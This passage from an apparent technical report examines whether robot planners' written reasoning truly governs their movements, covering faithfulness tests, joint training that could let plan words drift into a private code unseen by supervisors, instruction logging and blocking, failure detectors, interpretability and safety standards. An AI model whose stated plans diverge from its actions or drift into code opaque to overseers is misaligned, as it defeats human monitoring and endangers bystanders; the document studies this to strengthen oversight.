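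Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the same point formally. They split a driving model's output into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂, a manoeuvre z₃ and the path a, and check whether five pairs of these (with the camera image o counted as the first element) fit together. If R is 1 for a pair that fits and 0 for one that doesn't, the consistency of the whole is

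F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

A model that is faithful by their definition always has F = 1. A model with F = 1 may still be unfaithful, because it could write text consistent with the path while computing the path in another way. Their definition also requires the path to depend on the image only through the text, which is too strict for a robot arm because it needs the image to find the rim of the plate.

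Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in a simulator that looks unlike its training footage. They consider the effects they measured upper bounds, because a model that can't use its cameras well may rely more on its text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the texts of four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. In the single scene that *CausalDriveBench* (2026) examined this way, contradictory texts didn't change Alpamayo 1.5's path.

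Karnik and colleagues steered the model's text in 300 difficult driving clips, and collisions fell from 46 to 32. The model also made more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total loss of speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If those totals cover all the statements, the average slowdown after each one was well under a centimetre per second, so the drop in collisions is the more persuasive result.

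These findings can all be true, because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and an effect that looks small beside it can still prevent a crash. But a driver or bystander can't infer from them how the car will respond to its text in the scene in front of them.

### Google DeepMind's claim about thinking traces

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* states that thinking traces significantly improve interpretability, because people can use them to predict the robot's next steps, and that they also make the robot safer and easier to trust. Its evidence, which it describes as qualitative, consists of examples in which the movement is consistent with the text, as in the tennis-ball task.

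ORION's text also matched its driving. The examples show that a trace can match a movement, but not how often it does or whether the movement depends on it. Progress scores were higher with thinking on, which shows that the traces have some effect, but not whether the meaning of the text matters. The model adds each trace to the context it uses to choose actions. If that context still contains the user's instruction, as it normally would, the model could act on the instruction directly and bypass the trace.

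A test with human observers could directly measure interpretability in the developers' sense. Observers would see the camera image and the instruction at randomly chosen moments and predict the robot's next movement. Half of them would also see the trace. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would show how much the trace helps. It may be small when a cup is the only object within reach, because the movement is easy to predict without the trace.

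A second test would edit the trace. Manalu and colleagues provide a good template, because they allow for the possibility that a model reacts to any change of wording. They measure how far an edit T moves the path from the one that follows the unedited text, and subtract the effect of a mere paraphrase:

Δ_T = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_paraphrase, a_self)

D is the distance between two paths. If changing "plate" to "cup" in the written plan moved the end of the gripper's path by 9 centimetres, and a paraphrase moved it by 2, the change in meaning would account for the other 7. The edits include reversing the decision, borrowing a decision from another scene, and deleting the text. Because D measures only distance, a test on a robot arm should also record whether the gripper moved towards the newly named object.

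A test of whether the written plan determines the movement also needs a control used by Nguyen and colleagues, who reinserted each model's own plan unchanged and confirmed that the path stayed exactly the same. The scenes should allow several tasks, as those in LIBERO-Goal do, and in some trials the instruction should conflict with the plan. Manalu and colleagues also edit the images, removing an object cited in the plan as a reason and checking whether both the plan and the path change. For example, a plan that still mentions avoiding a knife after the knife has been erased from the image would be suspect.

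Finally, the developers would have to publish the mismatch rate in a random sample of movements, broken down by task and robot. The sample need not be very large. If 300 independent movements contained no mismatch, the true rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence.

### How joint training could change what the words mean

All these tests examine a finished model, but training can weaken the link between text and movement or change what the words stand for. Suppose a developer trains a planner and a motor policy together, with a reward J that depends only on whether the table ends up clear. Let σ be a swap of two phrases, "pick up the plate" and "pick up the cup". If the planner starts to write each phrase in place of the other, and the motor policy learns to reverse the swap, every movement stays the same, and so does the reward:

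J(σ∘π_high, π_low∘σ⁻¹) = J(π_high, π_low)

This is the same freedom that lets an engineer rotate Helix's vectors without changing what the robot does. The reward is the same whether the model writes plain English or a private code made of English words. A complete switch to such a code is unlikely, because the model starts from ordinary language and changes in small steps. Gradual drift is more plausible. A phrase might become shorter, or an odd word might come to mean "slowly", and nothing in the reward would correct it.

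Training both parts for success can also make the words irrelevant to the movement, even if they keep their ordinary meaning. Foutter and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared Alpamayo on 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning, with a person judging the texts. The paths often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse. ORION's reaction to "depicts" is closer to a private code. Its developers trained its parts jointly, but that doesn't prove joint training caused the reaction.

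Separate training should reduce the pressure, because the equation above works only if both parts change together. Hi Robot's motor policy learned its vocabulary from labelled clips. If such a policy is frozen and a planner writes "cup" when the task calls for the plate, the robot picks up the cup and the planner loses its reward. This ties the planner's words to their ordinary meaning, though imperfectly, since a planner trained by reinforcement learning might learn to use a meaningless phrase that happens to make a particular motor policy move well.

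Joint training can penalise a model for departing from ordinary wording. Wu and colleagues do this by giving half the weight of their loss to reproducing annotated text, but this doesn't penalise the model for ignoring the text when it acts. Developers can also reward agreement between text and action. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning for this purpose, and its text had three to five times as much effect on its movement as that of its predecessor, Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit the reinforcement learning, but they also list a stronger VLM and more training data among the differences. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to spot inconsistencies between image, text and path, and used its output as a reward. By their measure, this made the model 18% more faithful than training on path error alone. Such rewards don't always work. DeepThinkVLA was also trained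 with reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its text, but its gripper still closed more often than it opened after the model generated a plan to release.

The case for separate training is therefore still an inference, because none of these experiments trained the same robot both ways and compared the results. A developer could train both versions and compare them using a method from the tests of Gemini's planners, in which a person operates the robot by remote control and follows the planner's sentences. If joint training made the robot better at clearing the table but made the human operator worse at it, the planner's words would have drifted from their plain meaning.

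## What a supervisor can do at a readable interface

In a hierarchy, the planner's sentences pass through ordinary software on their way to the motor model. With ER 2, that software is the developer's program, which runs each function call. The program can save the text, show it to a person, hold it back or pass it on. A program could also read the vectors in Helix's shared memory, but it would have nothing to compare them with.

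### Logging each instruction

Suppose a restaurant robot gets a new subtask every five seconds. After an hour, its subtask log has 720 lines, which a manager could read in one sitting. In the same hour, the motors receive 180,000 commands at 50 hertz, and a reasoner like Helix's would produce between 25,200 and 32,400 vectors.

The sentences alone make a poor record. To find out why the robot took a guest's plate too early, an investigator would also need the user's request, the camera image at that moment, the version of the planner and some evidence of what the arm did next. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that AI agents control through tools, lists a system called ETA that returns an execution record and new observations after each tool call. Without such feedback, a log can be misleading. If a developer kept the placeholder in Google's sample code, for instance, the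 log would show "success" after every step.

A motor model can also fail to follow its instructions, so the log should include the joint positions, which any robot can save. An investigator can then compare the instruction with the movement.

### Blocking an instruction before the robot moves

The developer's program can also hold an instruction until a person or another program has checked it. The same survey lists several automatic checks. Safety Chip compares proposed actions with rules about order and timing, blocks violations and prompts the planner again. RoboSafe also uses the robot's recent history, and either blocks the action or requests a new plan. Another system checks the inputs of a pouring command and then whether the robot can physically make the motion.

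A rule might forbid the robot to handle knives while anyone is sitting at the dinner table. A program can easily find the word "knife" in "pick up the knife", but it would miss "pick up the plate" when a knife is balanced on the rim. It also can't determine from words alone whether a guest has finished eating. A check that covers these cases needs the camera images, so it becomes another vision model that makes its own mistakes.

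A person could look at the table instead, but would have to approve 720 instructions an hour, and would probably soon approve them without looking. If each approval took three seconds, a five-second step would take eight seconds. ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which would leave time for approval, but by the time the robot starts that step, a guest who had put down her fork may have picked it up again. It seems more practical to ask for approval only when an instruction involves something like a knife or a hot pan.

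Blocking works only between steps, because the motor model keeps carrying out the instruction it already has. *Tripwire* (2026) tests a way to intervene during a step. A general-purpose model, acting as an agent above a motor policy, writes a short program that monitors the cameras and interrupts the policy when necessary. One program checks whether a person's hand or arm is close to the robot. In 168 test scenes with one motor policy, the robot touched the person in 86 when the policy ran alone, in 66 with an ordinary agent above it, and in 32 with the interrupts. The drawback of the interrupts was that 71 of the 168 attempts ended with neither a touch nor a finished task, compared with 45 when nobody was there.

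Software can still filter motor commands when there is no readable interface. CORE, another system in the survey, uses camera images to mark safety regions and filters the controller's output. A filter like this could keep the gripper away from a guest's hands whatever the robot's design, but it couldn't detect whether she had finished with her plate.

### Correcting the robot and replacing its planner

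Google DeepMind says that users can redirect Gemini Robotics 2 in everyday language while it is acting, and that the robot can explain its approach as it works. But a spoken correction takes time. "Not that one, she's still eating" takes about two seconds to say. If the planner needs another second to respond, a gripper moving at half a metre a second travels 1.5 metres between the start of the remark and the change of course. A spoken correction is fast enough to get a plate back from the kitchen counter, but someone who sees the gripper heading for a child's hand needs a stop button.

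If the robot keeps making the same kind of mistake, its owner can replace the planner and keep the motor model. Google DeepMind did this in its tests, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with ER 1.5 above the same VLA. The change requires no new demonstrations for the arm, and the motor model keeps the weights its developers tested.

Replacing the planner can still change the robot's overall behaviour in ways that task completion rates don't show. In a smaller comparison of 40 scenes, *Tripwire* replaced GPT-6.1 Sol with another model. With the new planner, the robot completed the task in 13 scenes instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance, but it touched the person in 17 scenes instead of 9.

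### Tracing a failure to a component

When a robot puts the wrong cup in the bin, a supervisor can check the log to see whether the planner specified that cup. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* makes a similar distinction to categorize the failures of its two planners on long tasks.

| What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: a wrong plan or a wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
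| Success detection: a step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the VLA didn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

With Flash, a developer would gain most from improving the planner, because planning caused 57% of the failures and even a perfect motor model would have removed only 13 of the 44.5 points. With ER 1.5, planning and action failures are equally common, so improving either would help about as much.

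The table also shows that the components aren't fully independent. Both systems used the same VLA, yet action failures fell from 13% with Flash to 9% with ER 1.5. The difference is larger if we assume the VLA had a fair chance only when the planning was right. It then failed in 13 of every 74.5 cases with Flash (17%) and 9 of every 91 with ER 1.5 (10%). Some of this may be chance. Flash may also have given instructions that were correct but awkward for the VLA, or its earlier mistakes may have left objects in difficult positions. In either case, the planner would have contributed to failures recorded as action failures.

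An engineer could not produce such a table from the ordinary output of an end-to-end model like RT-2. If the robot puts the wrong cup in the bin, the cause could be an error in telling the cups apart, interpreting the request or keeping track of the task, or the gripper may have slipped. In every case, the record is a series of motor commands produced by the same weights. To separate the causes, the engineer needs extra tools, such as a second network trained to detect object names in the model's internal features, or repeated runs with one part of the input changed. A single network that writes its next subtask, as π0.5 does, falls in between. An engineer can use its log to distinguish a wrong subtask from a wrong movement, although the same model produces both.

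The breakdown matters more when the planner and the motor model come from different companies. Without a log of what passed between them, each company could blame the other for an accident.

### ASIMOV-2.0: can a planner recognise danger?

People can't check every instruction, so developers would like the planner to refuse the dangerous ones itself. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large models can recognise physical danger well enough to do this. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, starts from the records of about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A model turns each record into a scene and proposes an action, such as warning the grandmother, and a second model criticises the draft. Five people then answer the test questions, and the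 researchers discard scenes on which the five disagree too much.

| Part | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenes | Name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how an action would change the risk |
| Video | 287 generated clips | Recognise the danger and give the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury |
| Constraints | 164 generated images, each with a robot's physical limits | Point only to objects that the robot can handle within those limits |

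The models did well at recognising danger from text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, which a planner has to do before it issues an instruction. The top models judged the effect of an action correctly 74% of the time and the severity of the remaining risk 66% of the time.

Even 74% accuracy is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions a planner would block, because only 41 of the 319 proposed actions increase the risk of injury. A model could misjudge all 41 and still score 87% if it got the others right. For a safety check, the share of those 41 actions that a model recognises as dangerous matters more than its overall accuracy.

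The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in written scenes. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second in 56% of the clips. Most of the smaller models did worse than the large ones, which is a problem because a robot that needs quick answers without a network connection has to use a small model.

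The models had the most trouble with the robot's own limits. One prompt limits each arm to 10 kilograms, requires both arms for heavier objects and forbids anything over 20 kilograms. The model has to estimate the weights from the picture. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rules. When the rule was that a simple clamp must not lift anything that would swing out of its grip, all three large models named above chose an unsafe place to hold the object. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* told developers that ER 1.5 had become better at refusing plans that exceed limits such as a robot's payload. Other models broke such rules so often that ER 1.5 could have improved and still break them in many cases.

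Jindal and colleagues then trained ER 1.5 on 200 more images with constraints. The model learned to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and point only to the allowed ones. It ended up with fewer violations than any of the other models, its reasoning became half as long, and its general pointing accuracy didn't change significantly. With a separate planner, a developer can improve the planner's judgement about safety in this way without changing the weights that move the arm. However, the researchers produced the training images with the same method as the test images, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format.

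The researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the company wrote the benchmark, generated the material with its own models and tested those models against its competitors'. Human raters supplied the correct answers, which limits any advantage to the company's models. The models tested date from September 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Refusing, asking for help and stopping near people

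ASIMOV-2.0 tests models with questions about scenes, but the models don't operate a robot. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that call tools. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests how well a planner enforces safety constraints and monitors its surroundings. Neither announcement gives a score, and both refer readers to the company's safety technical report on Gemini Robotics 2. Here again, the developer designed the benchmark and tested its own planner on it.

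Such a benchmark needs to measure task completion as well as refusals. A planner that refused every tool call would never approve an unsafe one, but it would leave the table dirty. Requests for help need the same check, because a robot that asked about every plate would save its owner little or no work.

An outside test suggests that current models make the opposite mistake. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 pairs of images and instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. Some are unclear ("Move that over there"), and some contradict themselves ("Give me the white bowl without touching it"). The best general-purpose VLM abstained in only 39.0% of cases. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models usually chose a plausible one instead of asking. With three plates on the table and the instruction "take that plate", such a planner would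 write a clear sentence about one of them, and a supervisor reading the log wouldn't see that it was a guess. Every case here calls for abstaining, so the result doesn't show how often the models would refuse a reasonable request.

A planner's readable answers make it possible to search for such mistakes automatically. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes tests in which one model generates misleading requests and another grades the answers. One request was for salt-and-vinegar crisps when the picture contained only a jalapeño-flavoured bag in the right colour. ER 1.5 pointed to the jalapeño bag, and the grading model marked this as a failure. Attacks on the VLA instead change its surroundings, for example by moving obstacles while the robot works.

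When ER 2 detects that a person has come too close, it makes a tool call that stops the robot, and it resumes work when the area is clear. Hansen and Xu report that this works on a humanoid and that ER 2 does better than its predecessor and other large models on a benchmark of human proximity. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the 1.5 models, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's model card says the model should not be used for any safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, such as healthcare or transportation.

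### What happens during five seconds of movement

Suppose the planner correctly proposes "pick up the plate", a supervisor approves only that four-word instruction, and the robot takes five seconds to carry it out. At 50 hertz, the motor model issues 250 commands in that time. At Helix's 200 hertz, it would issue 1,000, each with targets for 35 joints, or 35,000 numbers in total.

The motor model, not the text, determines force, speed and path, so the same four words can describe a slow lift of the plate from the free side of the table or a sweep across a row of wine glasses. Longer instructions could rule out some of these movements, but nobody could approve 250 separate commands, and a sentence detailed enough to specify them all would be as hard to check as the numbers.

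A planner that monitors the movement could catch some problems after approval, but ER 2 judges progress correctly only 57.4% of the time. If it checked one image a second during a five-minute task, it would choose the wrong stage for about 128 of the 300 images. A robot that stopped whenever the estimate looked wrong would hardly move, and one that waited for several readings to agree would react later.

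Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds key moments in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres in that time. Some errors must be larger than the average, and the figure excludes the delay before the model responds. ER 2 may be quick enough to notice that a bin bag is tied or that someone has spilled a drink, but it is too slow to protect a hand from a closing gripper.

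### Why every design needs a physical safety system

Collision checks, force limits and emergency stops act on quantities that every robot has, whether its networks exchange sentences, vectors or nothing. A collision check uses joint positions and the positions of nearby objects, and a force limit applies at the motors. Neither depends on why the arm is moving, so both still work when the planner misinterprets a request or the motor model fails to follow it. An emergency stop shouldn't pass through the planner, because it must work when the planner is slow, wrong or offline.

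Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* advises developers to connect the VLA to a reasoning model, which interprets the meaning of a situation, and to safety-critical controllers made for the particular robot, which handle collisions and force. The company compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

A separate system can catch the dangers a planner misses only if it doesn't miss the same ones. If the planner missed one danger in ten and the separate system missed one in a hundred, together they would miss one in a thousand, provided their errors were unrelated. But if both used the same camera, glare from a window could make them fail at the same moment.

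*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests a language model as the planner for a humanoid robot and addresses part of this problem. The robot's depth camera supplies distances to the model and to a separate compliance monitor, but it isn't a safety-rated sensor, so the robot has to stop whenever the camera disconnects. This rule wouldn't apply if the camera stayed connected but failed to detect a person. Other rules set numerical limits. For example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. The model receives the rules only once, at the start, so the test can show whether it still follows them later.

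Safety engineers normally ask for much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The standard ISO 13849-1 rates the safety-related parts of a machine's controls by how often they fail dangerously. Its level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours on average. A developer would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or 342 years on one robot, to show with 95% confidence by testing alone that a planner meets this limit. Certified hardware meets such targets through simple, redundant parts whose failure rates engineers can calculate, but no comparable calculation exists for a large neural network.

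### When stopping is itself a hazard

Cutting the power to an arm bolted to a table usually makes it safe. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the bolted arm "fail-passive" because it stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid has to keep balancing after it stops, so its safe state depends on the control policy, and it may have no safe state if that policy has failed.

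The balance problem also affects how far away people have to be. ISO 13855, a standard for placing protective devices, gives the minimum distance as

S = KT + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time until the machine has stopped, and C is an extra margin. For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a machine that stops in half a second needs 0.8 metres plus the margin. If a humanoid needed 1.5 seconds to stop without falling, it would need 2.4 metres plus the margin. These times are only for illustration, but the paper points out that the real one depends on where the robot is in its stride. The calculation has to use the worst case, when the robot is standing on one leg, and nobody has certified how long that takes.

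The paper proposes an external system that decides when the humanoid should stop and sends the signal by radio. The paper argues that engineers can build this system entirely from certified parts. But the receiver on the robot runs on a computer without a safety rating.

### What the standards and the law require

None of the protective measures that *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* takes from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires anything like a readable interface. These measures include slowing down as a person approaches, stopping at a minimum distance, and staying within set limits of movement, and a robot can satisfy all of them regardless of what passes between its networks. The standard covers only industrial robots, so it wouldn't apply to a robot clearing a family's dinner table.

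The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer. Its ergonomics requirements state that machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". These machines must also record data on the decisions of software that performs a safety function, and manufacturers must make it possible to correct the machines at all times.

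A written subtask such as "pick up the plate" would cover what the robot is going to do, but not why. The regulation doesn't prescribe a network design, so a developer might try to comply by adding a separate model to a robot like Helix to describe its plans. The operator would then have a sentence they could understand, but as with LCB's descriptions, the arm could move without using it.

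## Reading networks that have no readable interface

Defenders of single-network and vector-linked designs can argue that supervisors don't need a text interface, because they can inspect the network that moves the arm. Engineers can record the internal activity of any motor model they have access to, and they can test its behaviour before the robot enters someone's home.

### A failure alarm from the last layer

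*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network, also called SAFE, that monitors a VLA and estimates whether the current attempt will fail. Its developers had noticed that when π0-FAST was failing at a simulated task, the activity in its last layer moved into the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the activity entered this region when the arm dropped a pot halfway through.

Each time the VLA runs, the software copies the activity of the last layer just before it becomes an action. π0 produces one vector for every action in the chunk at each of the ten steps from noise to movement, so the software first combines them into a single vector e_t, for example by averaging. In the simpler of two versions, a two-layer network g turns e_t into a number, a function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

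s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

To train g, the developers need recordings of successful and failed attempts, but nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong. Training raises the scores of failed attempts and lowers those of successful ones.

The total grows even in a good run, so the alarm threshold has to change over time. The developers set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of successful runs. The alarm goes off when

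s_t > μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t. The margin h_t is wide enough that only a chosen share of successful runs, say 15%, should ever cross the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose the score rises by 0.1 per step in successful runs, and the alarm threshold is set 2.5 above that. After 20 steps of carrying a plate, the score is 2.0 and the threshold is 4.5. The plate then slips, and each further step adds 0.8 to the score. At step 23 the score is 4.4, still below the threshold of 4.8. At step 24 the score is 5.2 and the threshold is 4.9, so the alarm goes off four steps after the slip, or about two seconds if the network runs twice a second. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

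### Accuracy and timing on new tasks

The developers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four combinations of model and benchmark | 81.4% | 78.0% |
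| π0-FAST on a real Franka arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The real arm attempted 13 tasks, such as putting a knife on a plate, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On the three tasks held out from training, the detector scored 64.2%, which still beat the best alternative's 60.3% but is a weak basis for stopping a robot. The developers suspect that real failures were too varied to share one region.

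The limit on false alarms is also guaranteed only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On new tasks, false alarms stayed close to the limit in two of the five tests and exceeded it in the other three, including the one on the real arm. Even a 15% limit can allow many interruptions. If a robot tries to clear 200 plates and fails with 20, up to 27 of the 180 successes could trigger an alarm. If all 27 did, and the detector also caught 15 of the failures, 27 of its 42 alarms would be false.

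In simulation, the detector often raised the alarm before a person watching the recording would have taken over. For π0-FAST, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so these warnings must have been based mostly on the starting scene and the instruction. That would be a good time to ask for help, but predicting a failure from the starting conditions is different from detecting a mistake. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

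The labels determine what counts as a failure. If the task was "pick up the plate", a robot that smoothly took the plate of a guest who was still eating would be labeled a success.

### Finding "slow" inside a network

SAFE's score does not show the reason for an alarm. To find reasons, researchers try to identify what parts of a network's activity represent, then change those parts to see whether the robot's movement changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which both produce actions as tokens.

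Every layer of a transformer includes a feed-forward step, which adds up a fixed set of vectors w_i:

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

The input x determines only the strength f_i(x) of each vector w_i. The network's final layer turns such vectors into words or action tokens, so the researchers could apply it to each w_i to see which tokens that vector makes more likely. One vector in π0-FAST makes "slow", "slowly" and four action tokens more likely. Most of the network's vectors were still linked to ordinary words, although its training on robot data rewarded only actions.

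To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues picked a group of vectors associated with similar words and set all their strengths to one fixed value, whatever the cameras showed. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and up to 149% further with some settings. With the "up" vectors, changing only the second half of the network's layers worked nearly as well as changing all of them, while changing only the first half had almost no effect.

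The tests of π0-FAST used a real UR5 arm and groups of six vectors, with ten runs per setting. The "low" vectors produced the lowest carrying height of any setting, and the "slow" vectors produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the robot's normal movement was already high and fast. Six random vectors also had little effect, so the choice of vectors matters.

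These results are less practical than they sound. In the speed test, the robot executed only its normal actions while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done, so steering never slowed the arm. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model on recordings with varied heights and speeds, so its training data already included the kinds of movement they wanted steering to produce. Steering had more effect than changing the instruction, but the changed instructions were oddly worded, such as "slow safe place seal on blue plate". An engineer who wants a slower arm can also cap its speed directly. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

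### Features that turn out to be places

Steering would be more useful for choices that have no simple physical limit, such as which object to pick up. Several studies from 2026 attempt this, some with sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. To address this, a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

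Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features for basic movements and for meanings, and others that amounted to memories of particular training episodes. Fine-tuning on a small dataset produced more memorisation, while larger datasets and knowledge insulation favoured general features. A developer could therefore use these features to check whether a robot has learned to pick up plates or only to replay a few recordings. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used simpler linear methods to read and adjust features, and changed both the grip and the choice of object in π0.5.

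A feature that is active whenever the robot reaches for a plate may represent the plate or the place where plates were in the recordings. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests which by copying a model's internal activity from one task into the same model during another task in a different scene. The arm should go to the soup in the new scene if the copied activity represents "pick up the soup", or to where the soup was in the first scene if it represents a location.

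With π0.5, the arm followed the old path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean the movement resembled each task equally often. In tests with a real arm, the researchers moved a block 10 to 15 centimetres after recording. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the old position and closed its gripper there, sometimes on another block and sometimes on nothing.

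A label such as "plate" on an internal feature can therefore mislead a supervisor just as a written plan can. The same study found that all five VLAs it tested encode the instruction, but four of them give it less weight than the images whenever the scene alone reveals the goal. Someone who decoded "plate" from such a model's activity would know what instruction the model had received, but not whether the arm would follow it.

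Sparse autoencoders can also lose information a robot needs to act. Grant and colleagues trained one on the average activity of π0.5's 50 action tokens, and it reproduced more than 95% of the variation in that activity. But when they put the reconstruction back into the network, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. Processing each token separately avoided the problem in π0.5, while SmolVLA worked equally well with both methods, so a method that suits one model may fail on another.

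Labelling the features is also laborious. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders for five models. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people inspected a sample of features and a classifier then labelled the rest, so nobody had checked most of the labels individually.

*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by adding a small set of numbers that represents the possible plans, such as which object to take or which route to follow. A developer can use these numbers to select a plan without retraining the VLA. In simulated tests with π0, this raised the share of runs that followed a request from 48% to 94%, while applying the same guidance directly to the actions did not reliably help. The numbers still aren't readable, but software can use them as a fixed place to intervene.

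### Turning a latent vector into words

For a robot like Helix, translating the latent vector into a sentence would be more convenient. Cui and colleagues' word matching recovered a few words from such a vector. Newer systems train a decoder to do the translation.

*DualCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a VLA that reasons in internal vectors instead of text. A small language model (0.6 billion parameters) turns some of these vectors into sentences about the stage of the task, the positions of the objects and the next step. Another small network turns other vectors into a depth map of the scene. The developers present examples in which the output matches the images, the same kind of evidence Google DeepMind gave for its thinking traces. The decoder can also introduce errors. Because it is a language model, it could learn to produce the most likely sentence for a dinner table even if the vector contained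 something else.

A decoded sentence may also describe something other than what the motor part receives. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) calls its internal plan "verbalizable", but its action model gets keys and values from separate spatial tokens, which encode a path. Although the path comes after the reasoning and may well depend on it, someone who reads the reasoning is not reading what the action model receives.

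Reading a network's plan is also easier than correcting it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), which deals with language models rather than robots, a decoder turns internal plans into text, but the text never goes back into the planner. People can therefore inspect the plan without disturbing it, but changing "cup" to "plate" in the decoded text would have no effect. Correcting a robot's plan would require either a second translator to turn words into vectors or an ordinary new instruction.

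Another approach is to give the vectors a checkable meaning during training. The slow network in *DIAL* (2026) has to predict the image features of a camera frame H steps in the future:

L_world = ‖x_t − Enc(o_{t+H})‖²

x_t is the message to the motor policy, and Enc(o_{t+H}) is what an image encoder makes of the later frame. A person still can't read x_t, but software could search a collection of images for the ones with the closest features and display them. It could also wait H steps and measure how far the prediction was off. A sudden rise in the error might show that the robot's expectations no longer fit the scene, though only after the movement.

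### Testing policies in a generated world

Behavioural tests don't require access to a network's internals, but a real test with knives, hot pans and people can injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) moves such tests into a video model.

The researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, a model that generates videos from text, on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera images and a series of planned robot poses, and generates the images that the robot's four cameras would record. The policy receives these images and chooses its next actions, which the model uses to generate more images. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and marks it as a success or failure.

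To find out whether the simulator could be trusted, the researchers also ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, with eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. They measured how well the simulator ranked the policies with

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · V_ij

R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and V_ij is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 40%, 60% and 70%, and the simulator swaps the last two. The worst error is 0 for the first policy and 0.1 for each of the others, so the MMRV is about 0.07.

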